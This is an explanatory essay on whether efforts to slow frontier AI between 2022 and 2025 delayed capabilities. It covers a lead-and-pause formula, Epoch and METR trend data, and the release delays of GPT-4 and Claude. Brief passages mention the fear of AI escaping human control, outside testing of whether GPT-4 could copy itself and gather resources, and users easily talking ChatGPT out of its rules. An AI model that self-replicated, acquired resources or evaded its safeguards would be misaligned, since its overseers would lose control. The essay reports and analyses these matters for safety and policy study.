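# Did efforts to slow frontier AI between 2022 and 2025 buy any time?

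## What was tried, and how to tell whether it bought time

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the work of building their successors. Between 2022 and 2025, a few companies did most of that work, mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. During those years, some researchers, campaigners, funders and employees of those companies tried to slow it down. They feared that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control, with consequences as bad as human extinction. The term "safety advocates" covers all of these people.

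They reasoned that learning to build such systems safely takes time. If developers move from one generation of models to the next faster than anyone learns to control them, they will eventually build one that nobody can control. A longer gap between generations would leave more time to learn.

The advocates worked through the laboratories, through public pressure and through legislatures. The US government, mainly for reasons of national security, also slowed some developers by restricting their supply of chips. In order of date, the main efforts were these:

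- 2022: OpenAI and Anthropic kept finished models (GPT-4 and an early version of Claude) from the public for months.
- October 2022: The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in work on the most advanced systems.
- July 2023: Leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
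- September 2023 onwards: Anthropic, and later its competitors, published scaling policies, which are rules tying levels of model capability to required safeguards.
- 2023 to 2025: Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York wrote rules for developers of the most capable models.

Did any of this make more capable AI arrive later than it otherwise would have, and if so by how many months?

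### What the advocates hoped for at the end of 2022

In November 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published the first of two posts on LessWrong, a forum where many researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) argue about strategy. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were working on "buying time" and wanted 40 to 60% to do so. They reasoned that a year's delay would give everyone in the field an extra year, including the few researchers whose work they thought might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median researcher's. They guessed that an extra year just before human-level AI arrived might be five to ten times as valuable as one in 2022, because the field would be at its largest and could use AI assistants.

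They proposed mostly persuasion, because they believed the pace of AI development depended largely on how worried the laboratories' leaders and researchers were, and on whether those people had something concrete to do about it. Their second post, *Ways to buy time* (2022), lists conversations with researchers, demonstrations of models misbehaving, limits on publishing results that would help others build stronger systems, and tests that could lead a company to postpone a launch. They wrote that, in the best case, such tests would lead several laboratories to slow down and add years to the time available. The plan hardly involves governments, and the three admitted they had little experience in that area.

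In December 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged the many people in the field who had dismissed the idea of slowing AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) took slowing to include less AI progress overall, a shift of effort away from the riskiest lines of work, and a halt to particular kinds of research until somebody could show that they were safe. The means she listed included restrictions on compute, the processing power used to train and run models. She held no strong view on whether people should do any of this, though her first guess was "probably". She objected to treating a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all. She also argued that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even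 though bacterial disease was killing some 300,000 Americans a year.

Larsen, for one, has kept trying to slow AI. In July 2026 he co-wrote a proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

There were two doubts about these hopes from the beginning. Larsen thought the strongest argument against his own proposal was the danger of handing the race to a less careful developer. He and his colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of such developers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied in the comments that many of the suggested activities would make powerful AI arrive sooner, because people who hear how powerful and dangerous it will be tend to want to help build it.

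### A difference between two dates

Time bought is how much later AI reaches a given level of capability than it would have without the effort to slow it. We can observe the actual date, but we have to estimate the counterfactual one. The time bought can be zero or, if Habryka was right, negative.

Rapid progress does not by itself show that an effort failed. Six months after the pause letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described work on advanced AI as "still charging ahead". At the one-year mark, the Future of Life Institute conceded that regulation had progressed but the technology had advanced faster. Both observations fit equally well whether the letter delayed nothing or delayed developers by a month or two, since progress could have been even faster without it.

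A slowdown also doesn't show that an effort succeeded. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) forecasts that growth in training compute will soon slow because investors are unsure of their returns and larger projects take longer to complete. An advocate who claimed such a slowdown as an achievement would be taking credit for the effects of investor caution and long construction schedules. Anyone who claims that an effort worked, or that it didn't, has to explain what would have happened without it.

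A company can even observe a pause in full without delaying its next model. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), a review of a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, records a common complaint about the six-month proposal: most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If they were right, a developer could have stopped training for six months and still started its next model on schedule.

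Arguments about delay also tend to treat events with quite different effects as if they were the same. A developer that delays the release of a finished model can spend those months training its successor. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) points out that developers who learn mainly from training go on learning while they hold a model back. A release delay may still slow the developer, because products bring in revenue, investors, recruits and user data, all of which help to build the next model. But a six-month release delay should not be counted as six months bought.

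A training slowdown directly delays the development of more capable models at the frontier. Other measures, such as chip export controls, may slow only a rival while the leader continues at full speed. The next level of capability then arrives on the same date as before, but the lead grows, meaning the number of months by which the first developer or country is ahead of the next. A longer lead buys time only if the leader slows down on purpose and devotes the months gained to safety. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in his own name, calls this "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026).

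### How much a pause by the leader can buy

In Carlsmith's account, a developer that uses its lead over competitors to slow down can do so only for as long as the lead lasts. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point by joking that if China is two years behind, the West should pause for 1.9999 years. This limit can be written as a simple formula.

Suppose the leading developer stops for *p* months. Its nearest rival is *L* months behind and continues at the same speed as before. Take any level of capability above the one at which the leader stopped, and say that the leader would have reached it on 1 January. With the pause, the leader gets there *p* months after that date. The rival gets there *L* months after it, whatever the leader does. The frontier reaches the new level as soon as either developer does, so the delay is the smaller of the two numbers:

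delay to the frontier = min(*p*, *L*)

As long as the leader's pause is shorter than its lead, each month of the pause delays the frontier by a month. Once the rival overtakes it, pausing longer puts the leader further behind without delaying the frontier any more.

Part of the delay may then disappear. Chips improve during a pause, money piles up and researchers go on having ideas, so the developer may move faster than before when it resumes. This is catch-up, and much of the literature discusses it under the name "overhang". If catch-up wins back a share *c* of the frontier's delay, what is left is:

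time bought = (1 − *c*) × min(*p*, *L*)

If a developer with a three-month lead pauses for six months, the pause delays the frontier by only three months, because rivals then reach the leader's position. If catch-up later recovers half of that delay, the pause buys a month and a half of time.

These numbers are hypothetical. The formula assumes that only one rival matters, that both developers are on the same path (so that "three months behind" has a definite meaning), and that the rival neither speeds up nor slows down when the leader stops. The share *c* refers to the frontier's delay, which is shorter here than the leader's own. To halve the frontier's three-month delay, the leader in the example has to make up four and a half of the six months it lost.

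The delay depends on who pauses. When one company stops alone, *L* is the gap to the next company, which may be short. When all the careful companies stop together, *L* is the gap to the first developer outside the group. Larsen and colleagues put that gap at more than six months. If it is six, the same pause and the same catch-up would leave three months of delay instead of one and a half. If every developer able to reach the frontier stops, *L* drops out and the delay before catch-up is *p*. This is the quantitative reason for preferring agreements and laws to restraint by a single firm.

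The assumption that the rival's speed stays the same is weaker. A rival that learns from the leader's publications and products will slow down when fewer of them appear, and then the delay can exceed *L*. A rival that sees an opening may spend more and shorten the delay. Grace uses a toy game to show that racing ahead need not be the rival's best reply. Each of two players has ten units at stake, and building AI costs one. If either builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything; if they survive, a player who built alone takes the other's ten. If the opponent builds, building means an expected loss of six units and abstaining a loss of ten. If the opponent abstains, building means an expected loss of one and abstaining loses nothing. So each player does best to copy the other, and a pause by one can make a pause by the other more attractive. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion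 but notes that it easily fails. A competitor who doesn't believe in the danger will race whatever anyone else does. For such a competitor, assuming unchanged speed would, if anything, overstate the delay from a pause.

Nobody knows the right value of *c*. AI Impacts describes two extremes. If an underlying curve of progress continues during the pause and the developer jumps back to it afterwards, *c* is 1 and the pause gains no time. If the developer picks up where it left off at its old rate, *c* is 0 and the whole delay lasts. The true value is somewhere in between. One reason to doubt full catch-up is that developers learn by doing, so a very large training run goes better if the same team did one a tenth of the size a year before. Full catch-up would also be harmful in itself, because the same progress would happen in fewer months, just when the models are becoming dangerous.

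Some historical evidence supports a low value. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (December 2023) reports a search of several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology, its key inputs kept improving, and progress then jumped back to the old trend. The search found no good example. The land speed record came closest. It stalled in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and hardly moved until a jet-powered car broke it in 1963. The record then rose very fast for two years but did not quite return to its earlier trend.

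But that evidence applies poorly to the pauses that advocates asked of AI companies. The study attributes the lack of catch-up to bans seldom ending completely, driving away investors and talent, and reducing demand for the inputs. A ban of several years might have all these effects on AI, but when one company stops for a few months, its competitors keep buying chips and investors have little reason to leave. So for short voluntary pauses, *c* seems more likely to be well above zero than the historical search alone would suggest.

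### Three questions for each effort

We can't determine from the formula what happened between 2022 and 2025, but it does show what to look for, which is whether anyone stopped or slowed down. Evidence of that would include a training run that began late or a team that moved to other work, but not a signature or a pledge.

Companies that held back a model or adopted a scaling policy might have done so anyway. Companies delay models to fix faults, to wait for computing capacity or to time a launch, and a company that adopts a scaling policy may be writing down what it already intended. Some advocates left a record of their part. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), a writer connected with the foundation Open Philanthropy describes spending much of the preceding few months helping to get such policies adopted. This is good evidence of effort, but it doesn't show what the companies would have published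 otherwise.

The delay may not have lasted, because a rival may have advanced the frontier instead or the developer may have made up the lost months within a year. Checking this requires a measure of frontier capability by date that is precise enough to show a difference of a few months.

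## The measured pace of frontier AI from 2022 to 2025

The research group Epoch AI and the nonprofit METR publish the two series that come closest to a record of frontier capability by date. Epoch gives each model a single score, and METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete. Figures for training compute and capital spending measure what developers put into their models rather than what the models can do. All of these measures grew between 2022 and 2025, and the two capability measures grew faster at the end of the period than at the start.

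### One score for every model

No single benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) stays useful long enough to show years of progress. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon answer nearly everything correctly, researchers write a harder test, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. It can compare two models that never took the same test through a third model that took both of their tests.

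The calculation gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce the actual results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a similar index that Epoch made from mathematics questions:

chance of a correct answer = σ(*a* × (*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Ability has no natural unit, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

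On this scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro about 154 in November 2025. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that had set a new record, and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. In the best fit, the lines meet at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

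Epoch AI then resampled its data many times and refitted the lines. In 90% of the results, the earlier pace was between 6 and 11 points a year and the later pace between 13 and 18. The date of the bend is much less certain and could be anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, because few models from that period have results from enough tests. Even after that, progress was uneven. GPT-4 alone held the top place for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record.

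The faster pace has continued. In an update with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models of the older kind had improved by 6 points a year. These rates differ a little from 15 and 8 because Epoch left out models from before 2023 and separated the two kinds of model instead of dividing the period at a date. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167 according to Epoch's page on the model, compared with about 165 on the trend line for that week.

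### How long a task a model can complete

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. To cover everything from GPT-2 to recent models, METR combined three sets of tasks. Second Thoughts describes the easiest set as 66 fragments of a software developer's work, each taking between one and 30 seconds. The hardest set consists of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

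In the METR results that Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about five minutes in March 2023. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025. The horizon doubled about every nine months between the first two models and about every four months between the last two. These rates depend heavily on the choice of models. Epoch's fit to the whole series shows only a 40% acceleration, in October 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019.

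Measured progress also depends on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that the model's horizon falls to 27 minutes at an 80% success rate, about the same as that of older models. By that measure, the release brought little progress in reliable performance.

In 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon data show no slowdown up to early 2026, but because of this limit they couldn't show one that began later.

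### Compute and money

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of 428 notable models since 2010. Its headline figure is growth by a factor of 4.4 a year, and its regression gives 4.7, with an interval from 4.3 to 5.2. Both are averages over fifteen years, so they are weak evidence about the years when people were trying to slow AI. In an earlier report, from 2024, Epoch AI recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary and also estimated growth separately for February 2022 to May 2024. That estimate was again 4.4, but its interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, which is wide enough to include a severe slowdown.

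In the 2024 report, Epoch also roughly checked whether GPT-4 was smaller than the trend predicted. It started from GPT-3, the largest model in mid-2020, and applied growth of four or five times a year. This gave between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) for the largest model of March 2023. Epoch estimates 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, so the model was about as large as expected for its release date. The check is weakened by the fact that the growth rates came from data that included GPT-4. Epoch acknowledges that data from before GPT-3 would have suggested growth of anywhere from three to seven times a year.

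Training compute at the frontier grows in jumps. In Epoch's list, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra set the record in December 2023 with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and no model exceeded it for 14 months, until xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 at 3.5 × 10²⁶. Growth of 4.4 times a year from Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have given about 3 × 10²⁶ by then, so Grok 3 made up for the gap. An observer in mid-2024 could easily have mistaken the gap for a slowdown. Grok 4, the largest model in the list, followed in July 2025 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The list ends in September 2025.

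By 2025, training compute no longer tracked capability closely. Epoch's central estimate is that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released five months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending, according to Epoch AI, and spending hasn't slowed. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). But these sums include projects unrelated to AI, and data centres take time to build, so spending figures are little help in dating a delay of a few months.

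### Whether progress sped up, and why

Two straight lines will nearly always fit a set of points better than one. Epoch AI's first analysis penalised the extra line to account for this, but didn't test whether a smooth curve might fit better still. In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a stricter test, fitting eight candidate shapes to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and an index from the WeirdML benchmark. The shapes were a single straight line, a line with a bend, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that steepen over time.

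Epoch judged each shape by its predictions. It fitted the shape to the early data only, measured its prediction error on models from the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This penalises a shape that fits past data closely but predicts badly. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, including one that avoids a false acceleration that can appear when companies release models more often. The main results held in all four.

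Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the test supports an acceleration but does not establish its exact size or shape.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch suggests that this is because developers haven't trained their models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It could also be because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too short a period to detect an acceleration reliably.

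Reasoning models are the obvious cause of the acceleration, but several things changed within the same few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens what succeeds. They also let models use more inference compute, the processing power used to produce an answer. Epoch can't separate the effects of these changes. Reinforcement learning works most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and the three measures that accelerated consist largely of such tasks. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

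There may have been another acceleration since. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of AI research inside Anthropic, based on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Outsiders can't check this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish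 defended the cuts by saying the details could help other developers go faster.

METR's result is compatible with Epoch's straight line. METR's result includes models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace. A company can also improve faster than the frontier by catching up with it. In Epoch AI's September data, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in November 2025, about four points below the trend line, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, just above it. Between those two models, Anthropic's scores rose at about 23 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier as a whole.

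### How short a delay could the series reveal?

Every score comes with an interval, and dividing the interval's width by the pace of progress converts it into months. In Epoch's first analysis, Gemini 3 Pro's score lies between 151.5 and 158.4. Those 6.9 points are worth about five and a half months at 15 points a year. For comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. The same conversion gives very different results for other models and measures:

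| Measurement | Interval | Pace | Width in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on the ECI, September 2026 data | 120.8 to 130.1 points | 6 points a year | about 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI, first analysis | 151.5 to 158.4 points | 15 points a year | about 5½ |
| Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI, September 2026 data | 151.3 to 155.1 points | 14 points a year | about 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, time horizon | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | doubling every 4 months | about 14 |
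| GPT-4, training compute | 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.4 times a year | about 14 |

The series are least precise for the years when safety advocates first tried to slow AI. At 6 to 8 points a year, the six-month pause requested in the pause letter equals 3 or 4 points of progress, less than half the width of GPT-4's interval. Slow progress makes the problem worse because the same error in points then corresponds to more months. METR attributes the very high upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon to a shortage of test data, according to The Decoder.

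These widths are only a rough guide to the smallest delay one could detect, because the scores of different models share some errors. If Epoch has misjudged the difficulty of a benchmark that both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro took, both scores will be off in the same direction, and the difference between them will be more accurate than either score. The intervals therefore exaggerate the uncertainty in comparisons between models released at about the same time. But averaging over more models doesn't reduce an error that affects all of them. If developers train ever harder for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, the whole frontier will appear to move faster than it does on other work.

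A calculation by Epoch AI comes closer to what is needed. It uses the past scatter of record models around the trend line to work out a range that should contain the next record with 90% probability. The summer of 2026 shows that this range is wide enough for a gap of months between records to count as normal. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June. By 1 September no model had beaten it, in a period that included OpenAI's August pause in some of its training, and the trend line had climbed to 165. Yet the bottom of the range was still below 162, so a new model that barely beat the old record would have counted as normal. This remained true until the middle of September, more than three months after the record, and GPT-6 Astra had arrived by then.

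Even with frequent releases and well-tested models, a complete standstill of about three months can look like ordinary variation. In early 2023, the range of ordinary variation extended more than six points below the trend line, or over a year of progress at the pace of the time. A lasting delay would be easier to spot than a short one, because model after model would fall below the line. But the line must be drawn from data that predate the delay, and very little such data exists for efforts in 2022 and 2023.

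Epoch and METR date models by their public release, so readers can't tell a release delay from a training slowdown using the graphs alone.

### What faster progress does and doesn't rule out

Between April 2024 and December 2025, the frontier gained about 26 points. If the trend before April 2024 had continued, it would have gained 14 and wouldn't have reached the same level until about May 2027. By this comparison, AI reached its December 2025 level about 17 months early, a discouraging result for anyone who wanted to buy time.

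But reasoning models would very probably have appeared whether or not anyone tried to slow AI, so the old trend is a poor guide to what would have happened without those efforts. If the efforts had delayed reasoning models by three months, the series would show the same two lines, with the bend three months later than it would otherwise have been. Epoch can place the bend only within a 17-month period, so nobody could tell from the series that the efforts had bought three months.

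Efforts to slow AI may also have affected the old trend, which covers the first chip export controls, the months when OpenAI held GPT-4 back and the year after the pause letter. If any of these slowed the frontier, they also lowered the baseline, making the later acceleration look greater than it was. Infobae reports that METR listed a related caveat about its estimate for Anthropic, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. Low growth could have many causes, and the caveat is not evidence that safety advocates were one of them.

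The data rule out a large and lasting slowdown relative to the earlier trend. The bottom of Epoch's interval for the later pace, 13 points a year, is above the top of its interval for the earlier pace, 11. If some effort had halved the earlier pace from April 2024 onwards, the frontier would have been about 19 points lower in December 2025, a difference much larger than any error in the table. Progress on WeirdML, the one measure without an acceleration, was steady. For work that a computer can't easily check, there is much less evidence either for or against a slowdown.

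## Restraint inside the laboratories: models held back and pledges made together

The data on capabilities over time are too coarse to show a delay of two or three months, so evidence of such a delay has to come from what the companies did. In the best-documented case, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. Anthropic and Google also had chatbots in 2022 that they withheld from the public.

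### What OpenAI did with GPT-4 before its release

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks published at its release, says the company spent those months testing the model and fixing problems. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside specialists, eventually more than 50, in fields from chemistry to disinformation. They tried to provoke harmful answers, and OpenAI used what they found to retrain the model. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably couldn't yet.

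OpenAI also gave a reason that had nothing to do with the model's own faults. It worried that releasing such a system could start a race in which safety standards fall and powerful AI arrives sooner. OpenAI called this "acceleration risk" and named it as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated revision before the launch. (Some copies of the card give eight months.)

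OpenAI tried to measure the risk by recruiting people with good records in forecasting competitions and asking them how changes to the launch would affect signs of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would less publicity. OpenAI released the model anyway. It didn't publish the size of the predicted effect, so outsiders can't tell whether the benefit it gave up was large or trivial.

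### Was the model ready any earlier?

One objection is that GPT-4 needed those months to become a product at all. Developers build a model like GPT-4 in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts it to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. GPT-4 finished pre-training in August 2022.

Most of the model's ability already existed by then. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) finds that the pre-trained model did as well on average as the fine-tuned one on multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI had also sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 without such fine-tuning, so it could have offered the pre-trained GPT-4 to programmers.

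But a pre-trained model makes a poor chatbot, and even the specialists OpenAI hired to attack GPT-4 found that version hard to use. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Fortune that the company spent about six months making the model both safer and easier to use (Jeremy Kahn, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, 2023). The same work served both purposes. For instance, it raised accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%, an improvement that a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would also have wanted.

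Some of the work on GPT-4 couldn't have happened much sooner, because it used feedback from users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. In February 2023 Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, where it scolded users who corrected it. That suggests the fine-tuning, at least of Microsoft's version, was still poor half a year after pre-training ended.

ChatGPT's launch suggests an upper limit on how much of the delay was due to caution. In November 2022 OpenAI released a chatbot that made things up and that users could easily talk out of its rules. If OpenAI had held GPT-4 to the same low standard, and if the fine-tuning of the two models had reached a similar stage, it could have released GPT-4 at about the same time. On those assumptions, caution accounts for at most three and a half of the seven months, or a little over two if the delay is counted as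 ending when Bing's users got access. If GPT-4's fine-tuning was less advanced than ChatGPT's, caution accounts for less of the delay, perhaps none.

### Did work on the next model slow down?

This was a release delay, and nothing OpenAI published suggests that it also slowed training. In April 2023, eight months after GPT-4's pre-training ended, chief executive Sam Altman said the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. Ordinary preparation could explain that gap without any safety motive, since a developer needs new chips, data and methods before a much larger run is worth starting, and about two years had passed between GPT-3's release and the end of GPT-4's training.

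OpenAI may also have slowed its rivals by keeping its methods secret. The technical report omits the model's size, training compute and data, and OpenAI cites both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, told Kahn that the main reason was competition, and that safety would become a stronger reason as models grew more capable. So if the secrecy did delay other developers by a few months, safety advocates can claim little of the credit.

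### Claude and Google's chatbots in 2022

Anthropic's case is simpler, because the company held back a model it had already trained. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before GPT-4's launch, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. The company said it was now beginning to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

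Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said in a podcast interview reported by NDTV that the company had held back its chatbot because it feared a release would "kick off an arms race". Anthropic felt free to follow once another company had launched one. Amodei estimated that "probably the world gained a few months" and said the wait had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

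Because the decision lost Anthropic customers, it is better evidence of sincerity than a promise would be. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analyses such behaviour as "costly signals", meaning statements or actions that bring political, reputational or financial harm to those who make them. But a sincere sacrifice can still achieve very little, and Amodei is not a neutral judge of what his own company's achieved.

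His estimate has two weak points. Claude, like GPT-4, needed fine-tuning after its training, so Anthropic probably couldn't have launched a good chatbot in the spring. If it could have launched one by the end of July, the restraint lasted about four months, until ChatGPT appeared. Claude also might not have caused the same excitement as ChatGPT did. OpenAI's business customers were already widely using the model behind ChatGPT without causing such a stir. Free access and a simple chat window seem to have mattered more than a jump in ability, and Anthropic might have launched Claude in a quieter form.

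Competitors can still learn about a model that is withheld from the public. Some outsiders suspect that OpenAI employees heard about Claude and rushed to release ChatGPT in response. Nobody has shown this, but if it is true, withholding Claude gained less than four months.

Google announced its chatbot model LaMDA in 2021 but still offered no chatbot to the general public in December 2022. Its leaders told employees that month that errors would damage Google's reputation more than a small company's. Google also earned most of its money from search advertising, which a chatbot might undercut. Its caution may have delayed competition over chatbots for longer than Anthropic's did, but its motives were largely commercial, so safety advocates can't take credit for any delay.

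### The race after ChatGPT

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a "research preview" and didn't publish a risk assessment like the one it later wrote for GPT-4. The public response alarmed its competitors. Google created a "green lane" to speed up internal product reviews and opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. Anthropic released Claude the same month.

The restraint of 2022 ended without anyone deciding to end it. The companies had not agreed on which releases were acceptable, and OpenAI could regard ChatGPT as a new way to use an old model. OpenAI was still holding back the stronger GPT-4, partly because it feared starting a race, but ChatGPT had just started one. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI conceded that quiet publicity does little to limit acceleration when people can easily try a new capability.

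Anthropic's reluctance to lead lasted a little longer. Its first two public versions of Claude were weaker than GPT-4, but then it released Claude 3 in March 2024. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commenter reports asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art. The company said it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out. *Artificial Guarantees*, the campaign group ControlAI's list of company promises and later conduct, contrasts Anthropic's earlier assurance that it would not advance the state of the art with its boast that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar".

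Testing times also shrank. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Its safety team had one week for its new tests for catastrophic risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which relays Washington Post reporting. Staff received invitations to the launch party before the tests began. One employee said "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI denied cutting corners, and a member of the testing team said they had completed all the tests, though on a compressed schedule.

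The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the decline somewhat. GPT-4o was a faster model of about the same generation, so OpenAI already knew much about its likely dangers. It also held back the new voice feature for further tests. The seven months for GPT-4 included fine-tuning, while the single week covered one set of tests. Even with the longer period, the Alignment Research Center called its own testing of GPT-4 "insufficient for many reasons", in a statement quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

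Still, by 2024 a launch date was determining how long tests ran. Governments later tried to restore a minimum testing period. In June 2026 a US executive order asked developers to submit models for 30 days of voluntary testing before release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order reportedly asked for 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

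### What the companies promised together

OpenAI made the most drastic promise in 2018, before the race began. Its charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, if that project shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety. AGI here means AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

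This promise could remove a leading company from the race, but it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualifies, and it requires nothing while OpenAI believes it is ahead. Even if OpenAI honoured it, AGI might not arrive later, because OpenAI would be helping the leader. The benefit would be that the leader no longer had to hurry. OpenAI never invoked the clause between 2022 and 2025, but nobody could show that this was a breach because nobody could show that the clause's conditions had been met.

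In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders test models more powerful than those already on the market before releasing them. They also agreed to share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. Other commitments covered labels for AI-generated content and research on social harms.

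The commitment set no minimum time for testing and did not require a company to stop if a test went badly. A developer could test for a week, publish the results and launch on schedule. If GPT-4o's tests went as OpenAI described, they satisfied the commitment. A careful company might have taken a few extra weeks to arrange outside testers, but OpenAI and Anthropic were already using them.

Compliance was uneven. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 signatories on their public conduct. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting models from theft. These scores depend on what companies disclose, so a firm that kept good security secret would score badly. A clearer lapse came in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before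 publishing a report on the model.

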